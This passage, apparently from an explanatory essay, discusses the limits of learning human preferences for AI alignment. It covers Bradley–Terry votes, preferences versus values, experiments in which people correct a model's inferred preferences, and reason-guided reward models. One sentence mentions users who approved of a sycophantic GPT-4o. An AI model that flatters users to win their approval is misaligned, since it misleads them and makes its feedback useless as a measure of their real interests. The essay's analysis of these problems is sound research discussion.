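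But under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a consistent mistake still counts as a preference. To tell the two apart, a developer could ask the annotator to check the facts and vote again. If she changes her vote, her first choice was probably a mistake. This inference assumes that people choose better when they know more, which is plausible but can't be proved from votes alone.

People also choose things that they don't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a media platform that tries to serve its users but sees only how much they use it. In their model, people can spend a long time on the platform but get very little from it, and changes to the platform can steadily increase use until people suddenly quit. Some changes in content that increase use make people happier and others make them less happy, so the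 platform can't rely on total use to judge whether a change helped them.

This is a theoretical model of media consumption. A paid annotator comparing two answers faces less temptation than someone scrolling through a feed, so the model applies better to people who vote while using a chatbot for their own purposes, such as the users who approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Preferences and values

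Even a well-informed choice that the person doesn't regret may reveal little about their values. The annotator who wanted a tuxedo may care deeply about the climate and still not want to hear about it while choosing clothes. She expressed a preference between two answers to one question, but her values would also affect how she votes in elections, what she thinks other people should do, and what she would feel guilty about.

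A pairwise label can also make an annotator seem to approve of a response that she only dislikes less than the other. Suppose both responses explain how to cheat on a tax return, and she picks the clearer one. The dataset records a preference for clarity but cannot record her view that a chatbot shouldn't help people cheat.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difference between preferences and values. In the Pell Grant example, even if the company knew exactly how much every user liked or disliked hearing about the grant, it would still have to decide whether students who need financial help have a claim that outweighs other users' convenience. The company would have to make this judgement about fairness however many votes it collected.

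The distinction hardly matters for much of what a chatbot does. For example, developers can learn that a user likes short paragraphs without a theory of values. When values do matter, developers can ask about them directly, as the PRISM survey did. The answers aren't fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes how people report their own values, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. But a survey still lets someone express a value that no available pair of responses would bring out.

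### Letting people correct the model

One remedy is to show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. In each experiment, the inferences covered ten dimensions that a language model had named in advance, such as "moral integrity" or "action intensity".

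Each participant made 20 choices. One group only made choices. The other two groups also saw three inferences for each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-point scale. Participants therefore did not write their own reasons.

The method averages each person's corrections into a set of weights $\bar\theta$, then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

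$$-\sum \log \Pr(\text{the person's choices}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards fitting the choices, and the second penalises extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards what the person said, and $\mu$ sets how strongly. Movva and colleagues' method for personalising prose similarly pulls an annotator's weight towards the average person's.

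Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting each choice with a model fitted to the person's other 19 choices. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, without corrections | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences re-rated for strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

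The gains in the first row are large, but random dimensions are a weak baseline. PCA dimensions, which have no names, did as well as the named ones on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. The names therefore make the model readable without reducing its accuracy, but most of the gain over random dimensions doesn't depend on the names.

Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four tests. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the settings for these results, such as $\mu$, using data from other participants. With the settings they had used during the experiment, only one of the four gains, of 1.8 points, was statistically significant. A developer would need a pilot study to find good settings for each new subject. Corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, which is also when votes are most ambiguous.

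Participants liked the corrected models better in all four tests. They preferred the corrected description of their tastes and rated its predictions as more accurate. This was true even for the group that confirmed or removed inferences about films, whose corrections didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps people simply like a description they helped to write. Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people often misunderstand their own choices would also explain the result.

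But the corrections may have been right in a way that the accuracy test couldn't measure. Someone who removes "You love action intensity" and then picks another action film may be wrong about her tastes, or she may be telling the model that she wants to watch something better. Predicting her next choice can't show which is true, because the test uses her choices as the measure of what she wants.

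Wojtowicz and colleagues generated 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, but nobody in these experiments corrected inferences about those responses. The low end of one dimension, sustainability, describes someone who "prioritizes convenience or cost over sustainability". If the model inferred this about an annotator who chose the tuxedo, she could remove the inference. She couldn't easily give the right reason for her choice, because none of the 15 dimensions is about relevance to the question. The closest is conciseness, whose description mentions tangents.

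Asking people to give reasons for their choices is more direct, although a fixed list limits what they can say. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between routes taken by a simulated robot. People chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. Adding this reward to the robot's ordinary task reward raised its success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This result doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, because the lower-scoring robot learned without any human feedback.

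Developers can test an annotator's stated reason by using it to choose the next pair of responses. If she says that she rejected the advice about second-hand clothes because it was off topic, they can show her two answers to a question about reducing waste, only one of which discusses sustainability. If she rejects the answer that discusses sustainability, her explanation was probably incomplete.
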